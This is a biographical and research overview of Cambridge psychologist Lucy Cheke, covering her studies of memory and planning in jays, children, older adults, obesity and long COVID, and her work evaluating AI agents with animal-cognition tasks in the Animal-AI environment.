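# Lucy Cheke: from animal memory research to AI evaluation at Cambridge

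## Training, posts and research on human memory

Lucy Cheke is Professor of Experimental Psychology at the University of Cambridge. She studies memory, planning and causal reasoning, and has tested jays, children, students, older adults, people with obesity or long COVID and, more recently, AI systems. Much of her work is about the tests themselves, and how far their scores justify conclusions about the people, animals or AI systems tested.

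Cheke trained in comparative cognition, which studies learning, memory and reasoning by comparing the behaviour of different species. Animals cannot describe what they remember, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour, and they often debate whether something simpler could explain that behaviour. Suppose a bird hides a worm and walks straight back to it an hour later. The bird may have remembered the place, or it may have smelled the worm. Because a bird with no memory could pass by smell, this test of memory has very little construct validity, the psychological term for how well a test measures the ability its users say it measures. Researchers usually address this by removing the worm before the bird returns and checking whether the bird still goes to the right spot.

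Cheke's early work centred on episodic memory, which is memory for particular events in one's own past (last night's dinner) as opposed to general facts (the capital of France). The psychologist Endel Tulving drew that distinction in 1972 and later expanded his definition of episodic memory, adding a "self-knowing" consciousness by 1985 and a sense of subjective time by 2002. In her doctoral thesis, *Episodic Cognition*, Cheke complained that research from 1975 therefore did not test episodic memory as Tulving defined it ten years later. She also found the definition circular, because Tulving had included in it that episodic memory is "probably unique to humans", so no experiment could ever find it in an animal. Many animal researchers avoid the problem by speaking of episodic-like memory, meaning memory for what happened, where and when, with no claim about conscious experience.

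### Posts in Cambridge

Cheke began studying the subject as a final-year undergraduate in Cambridge's Department of Experimental Psychology and stayed on as a research assistant. She then did a PhD at Downing College under Nicola Clayton, who works on memory and planning in jays and other members of the crow family. For her 2012 thesis, Cheke gave overlapping sets of memory and planning tasks to Eurasian jays, young children and Cambridge undergraduates.

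The dates of her later posts are less complete. A Sidney Sussex College profile, with a publication list that stops at 2017, describes her as a lecturer in psychology who teaches animal cognition, learning and memory, and eating behaviour. The OECD's speaker biography, *Lucy Cheke*, lists her as a lecturer in its 2021 version and an associate professor in its 2022 version. The University of Cambridge's newer psychology staff list has "Professor of Experimental Psychology", where an older university list has "Dr" and "University Lecturer". She therefore became a professor after the 2022 biography, but neither list gives the year. Some profiles include both titles. The University of Cambridge's *Lucy Cheke* page, which also names her as theme lead for neuroscience, psychology and behaviour in the School of Biological Sciences, has "University Lecturer" just above a sentence that describes her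 as a professor, probably because the older text was never updated.

Cheke is Director of Studies for Psychological and Behavioural Sciences at Sidney Sussex, where she oversees undergraduates' work in the subject. Her research group is the Cognition and Motivated Behaviour Lab. The European Moral Psychology Research Group's undated profile, *Lucy Cheke*, describes her work as being at the intersection of "higher" cognition and basic learning and motivation, with a focus at that time on memory in obesity.

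Cheke's main institutional link to AI is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre. Its Kinds of Intelligence programme compares machines, humans and other animals, and its stated long-term aim is to map the space of possible intelligences. An early University of Cambridge page lists the philosopher of science Marta Halina as the programme's director and Cheke as a member. Cheke's 2021 OECD biography describes her as the programme's recently appointed director, and her 2022 biography still lists her in that post. By 2024, the Leverhulme Centre's *Kinds of intelligence* page listed her as an associate fellow and Henry Shevlin and John Burden as co-directors. She is also an associate fellow of Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA). CHIA's undated profile, *Lucy Cheke*, also lists her as co-director of Animal-AI, a project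 that gives artificial agents tasks from animal research.

### From food-hiding birds to the Treasure-Hunt Task

In 1998 Clayton and the psychologist Anthony Dickinson published an experiment with scrub jays, birds that hide food and come back for it later. They watched where each jay searched to test whether it remembered which food it had hidden, where, and how long ago. This What-Where-When test needs no language, which also made it useful for studying people. In *Higher body mass index is associated with episodic memory deficits in young adults* (2016), Cheke, Simons and Clayton observed that research on memory in obesity had relied on word lists, and that recalling a list may have little in common with remembering an event. They built a computer version of the birds' task, called the Treasure-Hunt Task.

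A participant moves pictures of food around a scene, such as a desert with palm trees, and presses a key to "hide" each one. They hide the same items in the same scene twice, on a "day 1" and a "day 2" that run back to back, then repeat the process in a second scene. Testing starts about five minutes after the hiding. In the combined test, which comes first, the participant puts each item back where they hid it on a given day. This requires remembering the item, the place and the day together. The participant then answers simpler questions about whether they hid something at a particular spot, whether they hid a particular item, and which of two items they hid first.

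For the jays, "when" meant how much time had passed, but in the Treasure-Hunt Task for people it means one of two labelled rounds a few minutes apart, or the order of two items. People also receive instructions. But they still hide the items themselves, which most memory tests leave out. Cheke (2016) argued in *What–where–when memory and encoding strategies in healthy aging* that this brings the task closer to daily life. People put down their own keys, for example, and can choose a memorable place for them.

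Other laboratories have found some support for the human version of the what-where-when task. When they asked people doing such tasks whether they "remember" an event or merely "know" about it, people reliably chose "remember".

### Body weight and memory

The study of appetite combines Cheke's interests in memory and motivation. People with severe amnesia sometimes eat several meals in a row without reporting that they are full, and in experiments, altering people's memory of a recent meal changes how long it satisfies them. If obesity is associated with poorer episodic memory, the poorer memory might in turn lead people to eat more.

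In her thesis, Cheke studied overweight people for a more theoretical reason. Earlier research suggested that they have mild damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure on which memory for events depends. Cheke reasoned that if several tests all measured one episodic ability, such damage should lower the scores on every one. She ran two experiments, one of them within a GlaxoSmithKline drug study at Addenbrooke's Hospital. Memory differed in overweight participants but, contrary to the prediction, they did better on the Bischof-Köhler test, a planning test of whether a subject can provide for a future desire that differs from its present one. Cheke's explanation was that episodic cognition is a poor way to predict what one will want later, because current feelings bias it. The inference depends on the overweight participants actually having the damage, and she wrote only that they are "thought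 to have" it.

The 2016 study was a more direct test. The team recruited 60 people aged 18 to 35 and excluded ten who reported a history of mental illness. Of the remaining 50, 26 were lean, 16 overweight and 8 obese by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Participants with a higher BMI tended to score lower on all four parts of the Treasure-Hunt Task, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.35 (0 means no relation, −1 a perfect inverse one). They spent as long hiding the items as other participants did, which is evidence against carelessness as the explanation. The only errors that increased with BMI were those in which participants gave a correct location but for the wrong item or the wrong day.

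After allowing for age, sex and years of education, Cheke and colleagues found that BMI still accounted for a further 9% of the variation in item scores, 10% in order scores and 24% in location scores. It accounted for 6% of the variation in combined scores, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.085). That is awkward because the combined score is the closest measure of episodic memory and the main reason for having the task. Only eight participants were obese, which is also a weak basis for a claim about obesity. In a University of Cambridge news release, Cheke called the possibility of a memory deficit "of concern". In the paper, she and her colleagues urged caution because the sample was small and the task new.

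The design also cannot show whether excess weight harms memory, perhaps through inflammation in the brain, or whether poor memory leads people to overeat. A third factor might also cause both. The team had not screened for high blood pressure or sleep apnoea, and participants without a diabetes diagnosis could still have had problems with insulin. Controlling for education rules out only education as a shared cause. Other researchers have proposed a vicious cycle in which weight and memory each worsen the other, but a study that measures each person once cannot distinguish that cycle from an effect in only one direction.

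Changing people's weight would be more informative. In an earlier brain-imaging study, 20 overweight women followed one of two diets for six months, and their memory improved. But Cheke, Bonnici and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Obesity and insulin resistance are associated with reduced activity in core memory regions* that the study had no control group and used the same memory items before and after the diets. Their own study, which investigated mechanism, also measured people at only one point in time. They scanned 16 lean and 16 obese adults, matched for age, sex and IQ, during the Treasure-Hunt Task, and took blood to estimate insulin resistance, a state in which cells respond weakly to insulin.

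The team expected the obese group to remember less, but found no significant difference on any test. On the combined test, the lean group scored 0.4 standard deviations higher (p = 0.26). A comparison between groups of sixteen would usually fail to detect a real difference of that size, so this is weak evidence of no effect. The team then split the same 32 people at the median of insulin resistance, which moved eight of them into the other group. The more resistant half scored a full standard deviation lower on the combined test (p = 0.013). This was the only significant result among eight comparisons of memory scores, so it may be due to chance. BMI and insulin resistance also overlapped too much for the team to separate their contributions.

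The scans showed less activity in obese participants across several memory regions, including the hippocampus, even though their scores were similar. Cheke and colleagues suggested that the lower activity might reflect impairments too slight to affect accuracy, or less vivid memories. The testing conditions may also have hidden a difference in scores, since participants had fasted overnight and were scored correct on only 13% of the combined trials. The lean group's results were more useful for assessing the task's construct validity. In that group, activity in the left hippocampus and left angular gyrus rose both when participants hid the items and when they took the combined test, the two phases that require people to bind item, place and time. Earlier research had linked both regions to that kind of binding.

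A 2018 review, *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices in Obesity?*, still treated the extent and nature of memory problems in obesity as unsettled, and the two Cambridge studies do not contradict that.

### Ageing

The OECD's 2022 biography mentions Cheke's emphasis on "pattern, rather than sum, of performance". In her study of ageing, for example, the gap between younger and older adults depended on the test, whereas a total score would have shown only that older people remember less. She compared 18 adults aged 19 to 29 with 23 aged 60 to 77. The younger group did much better on the combined test, by 1.3 standard deviations, and on the order test, by 1.43. The gaps in recognising items and locations were 0.41 and 0.20, and neither was significant.

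The pattern has more than one possible explanation. When Cheke allowed performance on the order test to influence the combined score in her statistical model, age had no significant direct effect on that score. Older adults may therefore have more trouble with time, or with attaching times to objects, than with binding in general. The item and location tests also required only recognition, while the combined test required people to produce the answer with few cues, which older adults may find harder. Cheke raised this possibility and recommended that later versions of the task give equal help in each part.

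She also coded how people hid things: whether they used landmarks, kept items of the same kind together or put each day's items on a different side. Older people used such strategies about as often as younger ones, contrary to earlier findings that they seldom start using a memory strategy unprompted. Older people who used strategies more also scored higher on the combined test (r = 0.54), but there was no clear relation among younger people (r = 0.16). Cheke suggests that arranging things in the world puts less load on working memory than rehearsing them mentally. However, she did not assign anyone a strategy, so the correlation may arise because older people with better memories are more likely to plan.

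### Long COVID

During the pandemic, Cheke designed the online COVID and Cognition Study with Panyuan Guo and was its senior author. *COVCOG 1* covered symptoms and *COVCOG 2* covered cognitive test results (both Guo, Benito Ballesteros and colleagues, 2022). The researchers compared 181 people who had had COVID-19, or believed they had, with 185 who had not. Among the 126 with current symptoms, 69% reported brain fog and 67.5% forgetfulness. It was unclear at the time whether such complaints would show up on cognitive tests.

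The infected group scored lower on a combined memory measure after adjustment for age, sex, country and education (p = 0.001), although infection accounted for only about 3.5% of the variation. On a word-recognition test, they got 82% right, compared with 85% for the uninfected group, and took about 130 milliseconds longer to respond. People with severe continuing symptoms got 79% right, while those who had recovered got 86% and scored about the same as people who had never been ill. Feeling worse than usual on the day of the test made no consistent difference. People who reported forgetfulness did have lower memory scores, and Guo and colleagues argued that doctors should therefore offer such patients a proper assessment.

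Nobody in the study took the tests before falling ill, so it cannot show that anyone's memory declined. Positive tests confirmed only 65 of the infections. The team recruited partly through a long COVID support group on Facebook, where people with memory trouble may be more likely to volunteer. They also ran many comparisons, and most of the weaker associations were no longer statistically significant after correction.

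Other research also finds an effect but differs on which abilities are most affected. In a British study of 81,337 people, Adam Hampshire and colleagues found deficits even among people who no longer had symptoms, with the largest deficits in reasoning, planning and spatial attention. *The Impact of Long COVID on Cognitive Functioning* (2026) cites a later meta-analysis in which people did worse after infection on memory, attention, language and executive function. This pattern suggests a general disruption of the brain more than a specific memory problem.

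The Cambridge study also did not use the Treasure-Hunt Task. Its clearest results came from recognising words on a list, which Cheke, Simons and Clayton had considered a poor substitute for remembering events. *Dissociable effects of mild COVID-19 on short- and long-term memories* (2024) came closer to testing memory for events, with a task in which people had to remember where things had been in a particular context. People who had had mild COVID-19 had less precise long-term memory for those places than healthy controls, but their short-term memory was about the same.

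## Experiments on memory, planning and causal reasoning in jays and children

Researchers test for episodic memory in several ways, each based on a different idea of what it is. The What-Where-When test comes from Tulving's 1972 definition, in which the time and place of an event are central. Other researchers think episodic memory is distinctive because it picks up details nobody was trying to learn, so they ask unexpected questions. Others test planning because they think people use the same mental system to imagine their future and remember their past.

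In her thesis, Cheke asked how far these tests measure the same ability. She made three predictions besides the one she tested on overweight participants. A species that passes one test should tend to pass the others, children should improve on all the tests at the same rate, and adults who do well on one should do well on the rest.

### Planning in jays

The Bischof-Köhler test is named after a hypothesis of the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, who argued in 1997 that only humans can plan for a need they do not currently feel. On this view, an animal stores food because of a present urge and does not know that it will be hungry later.

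Cheke tested this with Eurasian jays, which hide food all year round. A jay that has just eaten a lot of one food temporarily prefers another, and she first confirmed that this affects both what the birds eat and what they hide. In the main test, each bird filled up on one food, such as peanuts, in a powdered or liquidised form that it could not hide. It then had 15 minutes to hide whole peanuts and a second food, suet pellets or raisins, in two trays. It got one tray back later that day and the other the next day. It filled up on peanuts again before getting one tray back, and on the second food before getting the other. A bird that planned ahead would put peanuts in the tray it would get back when tired of the second food, and the second food in the tray it would get back when tired of peanuts, regardless of which food it preferred while hiding them.

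Each bird had three trials. In the first, the birds ate their ordinary diet before hiding food, and they put both foods in both trays about equally. By the second trial, they were putting in each tray the food they would want when that tray came back. Cheke analysed four birds and excluded a fifth that did not reliably hide both foods. The key interaction, between trial, tray and food, measures whether the birds changed where they put each food over the trials. It was only just significant (F(2,2) = 24.95, p = 0.039).

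The difference between the trays was significant on the second trial (p = 0.030) but not on the third (p = 0.230). Cheke attributed the change to one bird, Hunter, who seemed not to have eaten the powder on the third trial. Hunter may have solved the problem another way, by staying hungry until the tray arrived, but the laboratory's scales were not sensitive enough to check. Without Hunter, the third-trial result was p = 0.059. This is a reasonable basis for another experiment, but excluding a bird after seeing its results adds little support to the original finding.

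The birds' eating is more persuasive evidence. They could eat while hiding food, and they tended to eat less of whatever they had just been fed (p = 0.053). What they hid followed a different pattern from what they ate (p = 0.021). A bird could avoid eating peanuts and still store them for later within the same 15 minutes.

### Could associative learning explain it?

Clayton's group had already run a simpler version of the experiment with western scrub-jays. Suddendorf and Corballis had objected that those birds could have learned to stop storing food that was worth little when they came back for it. This would be associative learning, in which an animal links an action or a cue with its outcome and needs no idea of the future.

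The two trays made that rule much less useful, because peanuts were worth storing in one tray but not in the other. A bird that simply stored fewer peanuts would have failed. Cheke accepted that a jay could still link each tray with a state of appetite, but argued that such a link would have to be strong enough to override what the bird wanted at the time.

Cheke also saw limited value in treating associative learning as the "simple" alternative to real thought, because it can be complex and flexible and governs much of human behaviour. An animal normally learns from an outcome only if it closely follows the action, but a jay recovers its food hours or days after hiding it. She suggested that episodic memory might bridge this delay. If a jay recalls hiding the peanuts at the moment it finds them unappetising, it can connect the two events and learn from them by ordinary association.

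This is a good argument against the view that evidence of association rules out memory, but it also means that success on the test cannot show which of the two was responsible. Cheke accordingly claimed only that the jays can act for a motivational state different from their current one, and left open whether they "pre-experience" the future.

### What, where and when

About a year and a half later, Cheke gave birds from the same group a What-Where-When test. Peanuts and suet were both still good after four hours. Peanuts "went off" after 28 hours, when the experimenters swapped them for baking beads, and suet after 52 hours, when they swapped it for short lengths of dowel. Each jay had at least five training trials at each delay.

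For the test, a bird hid both foods in one tray and, 24 hours later, hid both in a second tray. It got both trays back at the same time, 28 hours after the second session and 52 hours after the first. Only the suet in the second tray should still have been edible. As in earlier tests of this kind, the experimenters had removed all the food before returning the trays.

The four birds that Cheke analysed searched more often where they had hidden suet than where they had hidden peanuts (p = 0.011). They did not favour the newer tray (p = 0.671), and they did not search the fresh suet sites significantly more than the other hiding places (p = 0.224). The preference for suet may mean little, because the birds had hidden more suet than peanuts. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the three birds that had also done the planning test scored 0.25, −0.11 and −0.30.

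Cheke offered several explanations:

- Real food rots, but this food turned into beads and dowel. The jays may have thought it was missing and kept looking. (Magpies, however, had passed a test in which food became beads.)
- The beads and dowel looked very like the food, and the birds had earlier stored the same foods for long periods without any of it going off.
- The hiding places were about five centimetres apart, so a wrong guess cost almost nothing. Chickadees had passed a similar test at a large site and failed it on small boards.
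- The birds had to keep track of two rates of decay, two delays and 30 possible locations, which was harder than earlier versions of the test.

No bird learned during training to prefer suet over peanuts after 28 hours. Cheke warned against reading much into this, since a jay that finds a bead where it left a peanut might search either more or less. But if the birds never learned the decay rules, they would have failed the test however well they remembered hiding the food. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about their memory, and only three birds took part in both experiments, too few to show whether good planners also remember well.

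Eurasian jays have since done better on a different kind of test. In 2024 James Davies, Elias Garcia-Pelegrin and Nicola Clayton reported on seven jays that watched an experimenter hide food under one of several cups. The markings on the cups did not matter at the time, but the birds later needed them to find the food, and they chose correctly more often than chance. Cheke had doubted that this kind of test, a form of the unexpected question, was realistic for animals because it is hard to be sure they understand what they are being asked. The result suggests that jays retain incidental details of an event, but the experiment did not test whether they know how long ago the event happened. *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel* (2024) cautions that subjects can often solve what-where-when tasks in more than one way, so researchers should not assume that success came from episodic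 memory.

### Children and undergraduates

Cheke gave 106 children aged three to six a set of memory games. Sixty-eight of them played the What-Where-When game, in which they hid gold and silver coins in a "forest" and then in a "town". A toy crow then stole some of the coins, and the children had to point to where the rest should be. The children also recalled pictures, with and without hints. A week later, Cheke asked them unexpected questions, such as which animal had stolen the treasure.

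Scores on every memory test rose with age, mostly gradually. This fits poorly with theories that episodic memory emerges at about four, once a child has a sense of self that extends through time. The only sharp jump between ages three and four was in recall with hints, which many researchers consider the least episodic of the tests.

In one version of the planning test, children ate salty crackers until they were thirsty, and in the other they watched a video clip 16 times. They then chose a snack or a video for the following week. No age group chose the snack or video they normally preferred more often than chance, and six-year-olds did significantly worse than chance on the video version. Cheke excluded children who were not thirsty or bored by the end, and judging from the statistics, only 23 or 24 remained in each version. With four age groups, that is too few children to rule out modest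 ability in any of them.

Most of the correlations between memory tests disappeared once Cheke allowed for age. Free recall and recall with hints remained correlated (r = 0.31), but the What-Where-When game and the unexpected questions were unrelated (r = 0.001). In the published version, *The six blind men and the elephant* (2015), Cheke and Clayton concluded that the tests are not equivalent. They also found that a single underlying factor accounted for 47.9% of the variation in scores, and proposed combining the tests into one battery.

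There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Children aged four and over got at least 90% of the unexpected questions right on average, which left little variation for other tests to correlate with. The single factor was also strongly related to age (r = 0.70), so it may partly reflect older children being better at most things.

Adults avoid the second problem. Cheke tested 77 Cambridge undergraduates with a list of 28 words, a computer game about a pirate hiding treasure, and unexpected questions about details such as the colour of the pirate's shirt. For the planning test, the students ranked desserts for the next day both before and after a "taste test" that filled them with either chocolate or citrus. Cheke measured how much their choices for the next day shifted with their current appetite.

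Among the memory tests, only the treasure game and the word list had a linear correlation, and it was weak (r = 0.23). The unexpected questions had no linear relation to either. Holland and Smulders had found a positive relation between a similar coin-hiding task and unexpected questions, but their experiment ran over three days and used yes-or-no questions, so the different methods may explain the disagreement.

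More surprisingly, students who did better on the unexpected questions were more biased by their current appetite (r = 0.28, p = 0.014). Cheke attributed this to the influence of current feelings on episodic thinking, as she did her overweight participants' better planning scores. People who reason from general facts ("I usually like chocolate") would be less affected. The correlation explains only about 8% of the variation, and she examined many relationships, so the finding needs to be replicated.

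Cheke counted the result as a second problem for Suddendorf and Corballis, since a bird had passed their test and people with better memories did worse on it. But if she is right that people pass the test more easily without episodic thinking, the jays' success is poor evidence that they think episodically. It is still evidence that they can provide for a future appetite by some means.

Cheke concluded that the tests overlap but "can not be considered to be equivalent". She proposed thinking of episodic cognition as a system with many parts, which different tests draw on to different degrees. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether a jay or a four-year-old simply "has" episodic cognition.

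### Aesop's fable

Cheke's research on causal reasoning also raises the question of what a correct answer reveals. In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water is high enough to drink. In the laboratory version, which Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery first gave to rooks, the bird drops stones into a tube of water to raise a floating piece of food.

Cheke, Bird and Clayton tested Eurasian jays on the Aesop's fable task in 2011. Cheke, Loissel and Clayton (2012) summarise the results in *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?*. Two of the four jays tested learned within 15 trials to drop stones into water rather than sawdust. The same two also learned to choose objects that sink over objects that float. The other two were uninterested.

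The successful birds could have learned which tube gave food without understanding anything about water, because about a fifth of the stones they dropped into water brought the food within reach and no stone dropped into sawdust did. The researchers therefore ran controls, in which the jays learned to use a mechanical device when each stone moved the food closer, but did not learn when the chance of a reward was the same and the food stayed still.

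The last control was the U-tube. Three tubes stood in a row on an opaque base, with food in the middle one, which was too narrow for stones. One of the outer tubes connected to it under the base, so a stone dropped there raised the food in the middle tube. The food moved as it did in the ordinary task, but the hidden connection made the effect look impossible. The jays failed to learn this task even with twice as many trials. Cheke and colleagues concluded that the birds learn from the movement of the food, and that they learn more easily when the cause looks possible.

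They then gave 80 children aged four to ten the same tasks, with five trials each. In the choice between water and sawdust, four-year-olds beat chance only on the fifth trial, while children of eight and over did so from the first. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) report in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* that children of every age did about as well on the U-tube as on the other tasks. The team had predicted that children of about seven to nine would do badly on the U-tube, because they would know enough about water to think its effect impossible but not enough to suspect a hidden pipe. Some older children worked out that there was a hidden connection, but most just learned which tube was the right one.

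Jelbert, Cheke and colleagues tested wild New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools. All six learned to drop stones in training, but two lost interest before the end. Each crow had 20 trials per task.

| Choice | Crows tested | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Water or sand | 6 | 76% |
| Sinking or floating objects | 6 | 88% |
| Solid or hollow objects | 5 | 89% |
| Narrow or wide tube | 5 | 39% |
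| High or low water level | 4 | 87% |
| U-tube with hidden connection | 4 | 49% |

The 39% figure understates how well the crows did, because the wide tube needed about seven objects and the narrow one only two, so a bird that started with the wide tube made many more "wrong" choices. Counting only the first object in each trial, the crows chose the narrow tube 56% of the time, which is no different from chance.

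Jelbert and colleagues concluded that the crows have a real but incomplete understanding of how objects displace water, comparable to that of children aged five to seven. The crows' successes are mixed evidence for this. In the water-level task, every crow began by dropping at least three objects into the useless tube, then learned to avoid it. But in the task with solid and hollow objects, no crow chose a hollow one first, and two never dropped a hollow one. Either they already knew something about hollow objects or they just preferred solid ones.

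### Visual feedback and favourite objects

One rival explanation is that the bird uses visual feedback, repeating whatever brings the food closer. The U-tube task is supposed to count against this, because the birds fail it even though the food moves there too. But Jelbert and colleagues pointed out that a crow at the U-tube has to drop a stone in one place and watch the food in another. The tubes were also only seven centimetres apart, compared with 30 in the other two-tube tasks, which may have made them harder to distinguish.

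Four months later, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues published *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (2014). Six of their eight crows learned to drop stones. Four preferred the narrow tube, which no crow had done before, and one solved the U-tube with the connection hidden. When the researchers exposed the connection, no crow preferred the connected tube. If crows failed the hidden version only because it contradicts what they know about water, seeing the connection should have helped.

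*Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks* (2017) tested the feedback explanation directly in children and found that they can succeed without such feedback. According to the paper, nobody yet knew whether animals could.

The other rival explanation is that birds prefer some objects to others. In *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* (2016), Miller and colleagues found that existing preferences influenced the choices of New Caledonian crows but not those of children. This weakens the crows' most impressive results, because they scored highest when choosing between objects. Such preferences do not explain why the crows chose water over sand, because the stones were the same for both tubes.

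The U-tube results also show the limits of small samples. Twenty trials are enough to establish that a particular crow reliably picks sinking objects, and one such crow is enough to show that the species can do it. But four crows failing the U-tube task did not show that the species cannot solve it, as Jelbert and colleagues cautioned before another crow succeeded. A few birds also cannot establish how common an ability is, or whether individuals who are good at one task are good at another. The jays' planning result is less secure than the crows' successes because each jay had only two trials after the baseline and the evidence depends on pooling four birds.

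A bird may also fail a task for reasons other than a lack of understanding. In *Western scrub-jays do not appear to attend to functionality in Aesop's Fable*, Logan, Harvey and colleagues (2016) tested four scrub-jays, the species that had passed Clayton and Dickinson's original memory test. Two had not learned to drop stones reliably after more than 500 training trials. The other two learned but did not attend to which objects worked better, and one of them finished only two of the five experiments. The researchers suggested that the task may be irrelevant to the way scrub-jays live, or that the birds are flexible only when storing food.

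## Testing artificial agents with tasks from animal research

By 2019 Cheke was also applying methods from animal research to AI. She worked with Marta Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge; Matthew Crosby, Murray Shanahan and Benjamin Beyret, AI researchers at Imperial College London; and José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher at the Universitat Politècnica de València. All of them were also affiliated with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

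At the time, AI researchers often measured progress with games such as Go and StarCraft II. Programs had overtaken people at several of them, but were usually tested on the same kind of problem they had trained on. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) showed that a high score on such a test can largely reflect skill at one type of problem. They trained a simulated agent on mazes with a two-by-two layout until it solved 99% of them. It then solved 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of scrambled mazes and 41% of circular ones. A second agent, trained only among randomly placed walls, solved 64% of the two-by-two mazes but did almost as well as the first on the circular ones (39%).

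Researchers who study animals try to design tests that avoid this problem. Beyret and colleagues say the animal should already want food and have basic skills such as moving about. It should need the ability being tested to succeed, and nothing else should give the answer away. The controls in the Aesop's fable experiments were meant to rule out such giveaways. With AI, researchers cannot assume even the basic skills, because a program may be unable to get round an obstacle. Crosby, Beyret and Halina wrote in their 2019 announcement of a competition based on animal tests that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and "it is now time to tackle the easy ones".

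### Overstating and understating abilities

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz make the general argument in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, a 2025 comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*. They warn of two opposite errors that both come from assuming an animal or machine approaches a task as a person would.

Voudouris and colleagues use Clever Hans as an example of overstating an ability. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the controls that the psychologist Oscar Pfungst used to test the horse. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when he could not see the questioner's face, because he was reading facial expressions to know when to stop tapping.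 Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in image-recognition networks, which can match or beat people at naming objects but fail on images altered too slightly for a person to notice. They conclude that these networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

Tests can just as easily understate an ability. Researchers initially concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, because the dogs often failed to find a reward that an experimenter had moved out of sight inside a container. Later research showed that the dogs were following the container. Language models have had a similar problem adding large numbers. They process text in chunks called tokens, and they may split a long number in an unhelpful way because a common number such as 100 is a single token. Splitting numbers from right to left can greatly improve the results.

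Voudouris and colleagues infer from this that the models can do arithmetic but that the usual format hinders them. That is a reasonable conclusion about ability, but a wrong answer still matters, whatever its cause, to someone who relies on a model to add up a bill. Adjusting a test until the subject passes is also risky, because the easier version may no longer require the ability it was meant to test.

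Cheke made a similar case in a lecture at the Simons Institute. Class Central's *A Comparative Cognition Approach to Evaluating AI Capabilities* summarises the lecture as comparing animals and AI systems, two kinds of "black box" whose behaviour can look clever but turn out to be inflexible or depend on shortcuts. In a preprint of the 2025 comment, *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, she and her co-authors also say that one reason to find out what AI can and cannot do is to be able to use it safely.

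### The arena

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulation that looks like a simple video game. The agent is a ball one unit wide in a fenced square arena 40 units across. It has a single camera and can move forwards and backwards and turn in six-degree steps. Gravity, friction and collisions work roughly as they do in the real world.

The food consists of coloured balls. A green ball adds points and ends the round, while a yellow one adds points and usually lets the round continue. A red ball or a red patch of floor subtracts points and ends the round. Orange floor subtracts points for as long as the agent stays on it. The score also drops slightly at every time step, which rewards speed.

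Experimenters can build many kinds of apparatus from ramps, walls, tunnels, boxes the agent can push, and L- and U-shaped objects that can serve as tools. Some of the walls and tunnels are transparent. Experimenters can also turn out the lights, which turns the camera image black.

For the competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, the organisers gave entrants the arena and all the objects and let them design their own training, but kept the tests secret. There were 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions, and entrants who submitted an agent learned only how many it had passed. Developers could therefore train an agent with every object, but not on the particular arrangements used in the tests. To pass, an agent had to reach a set number of points, which usually meant collecting as much food as possible in the time.

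### Food behind a wall

One group of tasks tested object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) give an example in a later paper, also called *The Animal-AI Environment*. The agent is held still while a green ball, which represents food, drops behind a wall in front of it. Once free to move, the agent has to find the ball, which its camera no longer shows.

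Heading for visible food, the simplest rival explanation for an agent's success, is not enough to pass the object-permanence tests. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, wrote a program that steered towards any visible food by comparing the colours on the left and right of the image. It passed none of the 90 tests.

An agent might also use other shortcuts, such as continuing in the direction where it last saw the ball or searching the whole arena. A stricter test, based on experiments on chicks, would use two screens, one too small to hide the object. A subject that understands where the object must be should look behind the larger screen.

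A control task is also needed when an agent fails, because the agent may simply be unable to steer round a wall. A similar task with the food in view would show whether this is the problem. In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Voudouris, Liu, Cheke and others gave three object-permanence tasks and a range of control tasks to children and to several artificial agents. Some agents moved at random, others followed fixed rules, and two had been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The children did well on all the tasks, but the trained agents had mixed results.

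### The 2019 competition

Sixty teams worked on their agents for four months, and most used reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of tests passed for some task types. The averages cover only the entries that beat the simple food-chasing program overall.

| Task | Food-chasing program | Best entry | Average entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two arms of a maze | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
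| Going round a barrier | 0.0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Choosing the larger number of rewards | 41.1 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| Food affected by gravity or supports | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Using objects as tools | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |

The best entry on object permanence, an agent called ironbar, passed 23 of the 90 tests, according to the Animal-AI Olympics website. In their slides *"Low-Level" Cognitive Skills*, Cheke, Halina and Crosby still concluded that no agents "demonstrated this skill". This is fair if having a skill means reliably passing the different versions of a task. Crosby and colleagues reported that the best agents did so only on introductory tasks and some mazes.

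The competition also produced an example of the opposite error. On tasks involving gravity, the average entry did worse than the food-chasing program. When the organisers watched the agents, they found that many did not recognise food in the top half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. Those agents could fail a gravity task before it tested their understanding of gravity. The same weakness may have lowered their scores on object-permanence tasks in which the food fell from above.

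### Children and competition agents

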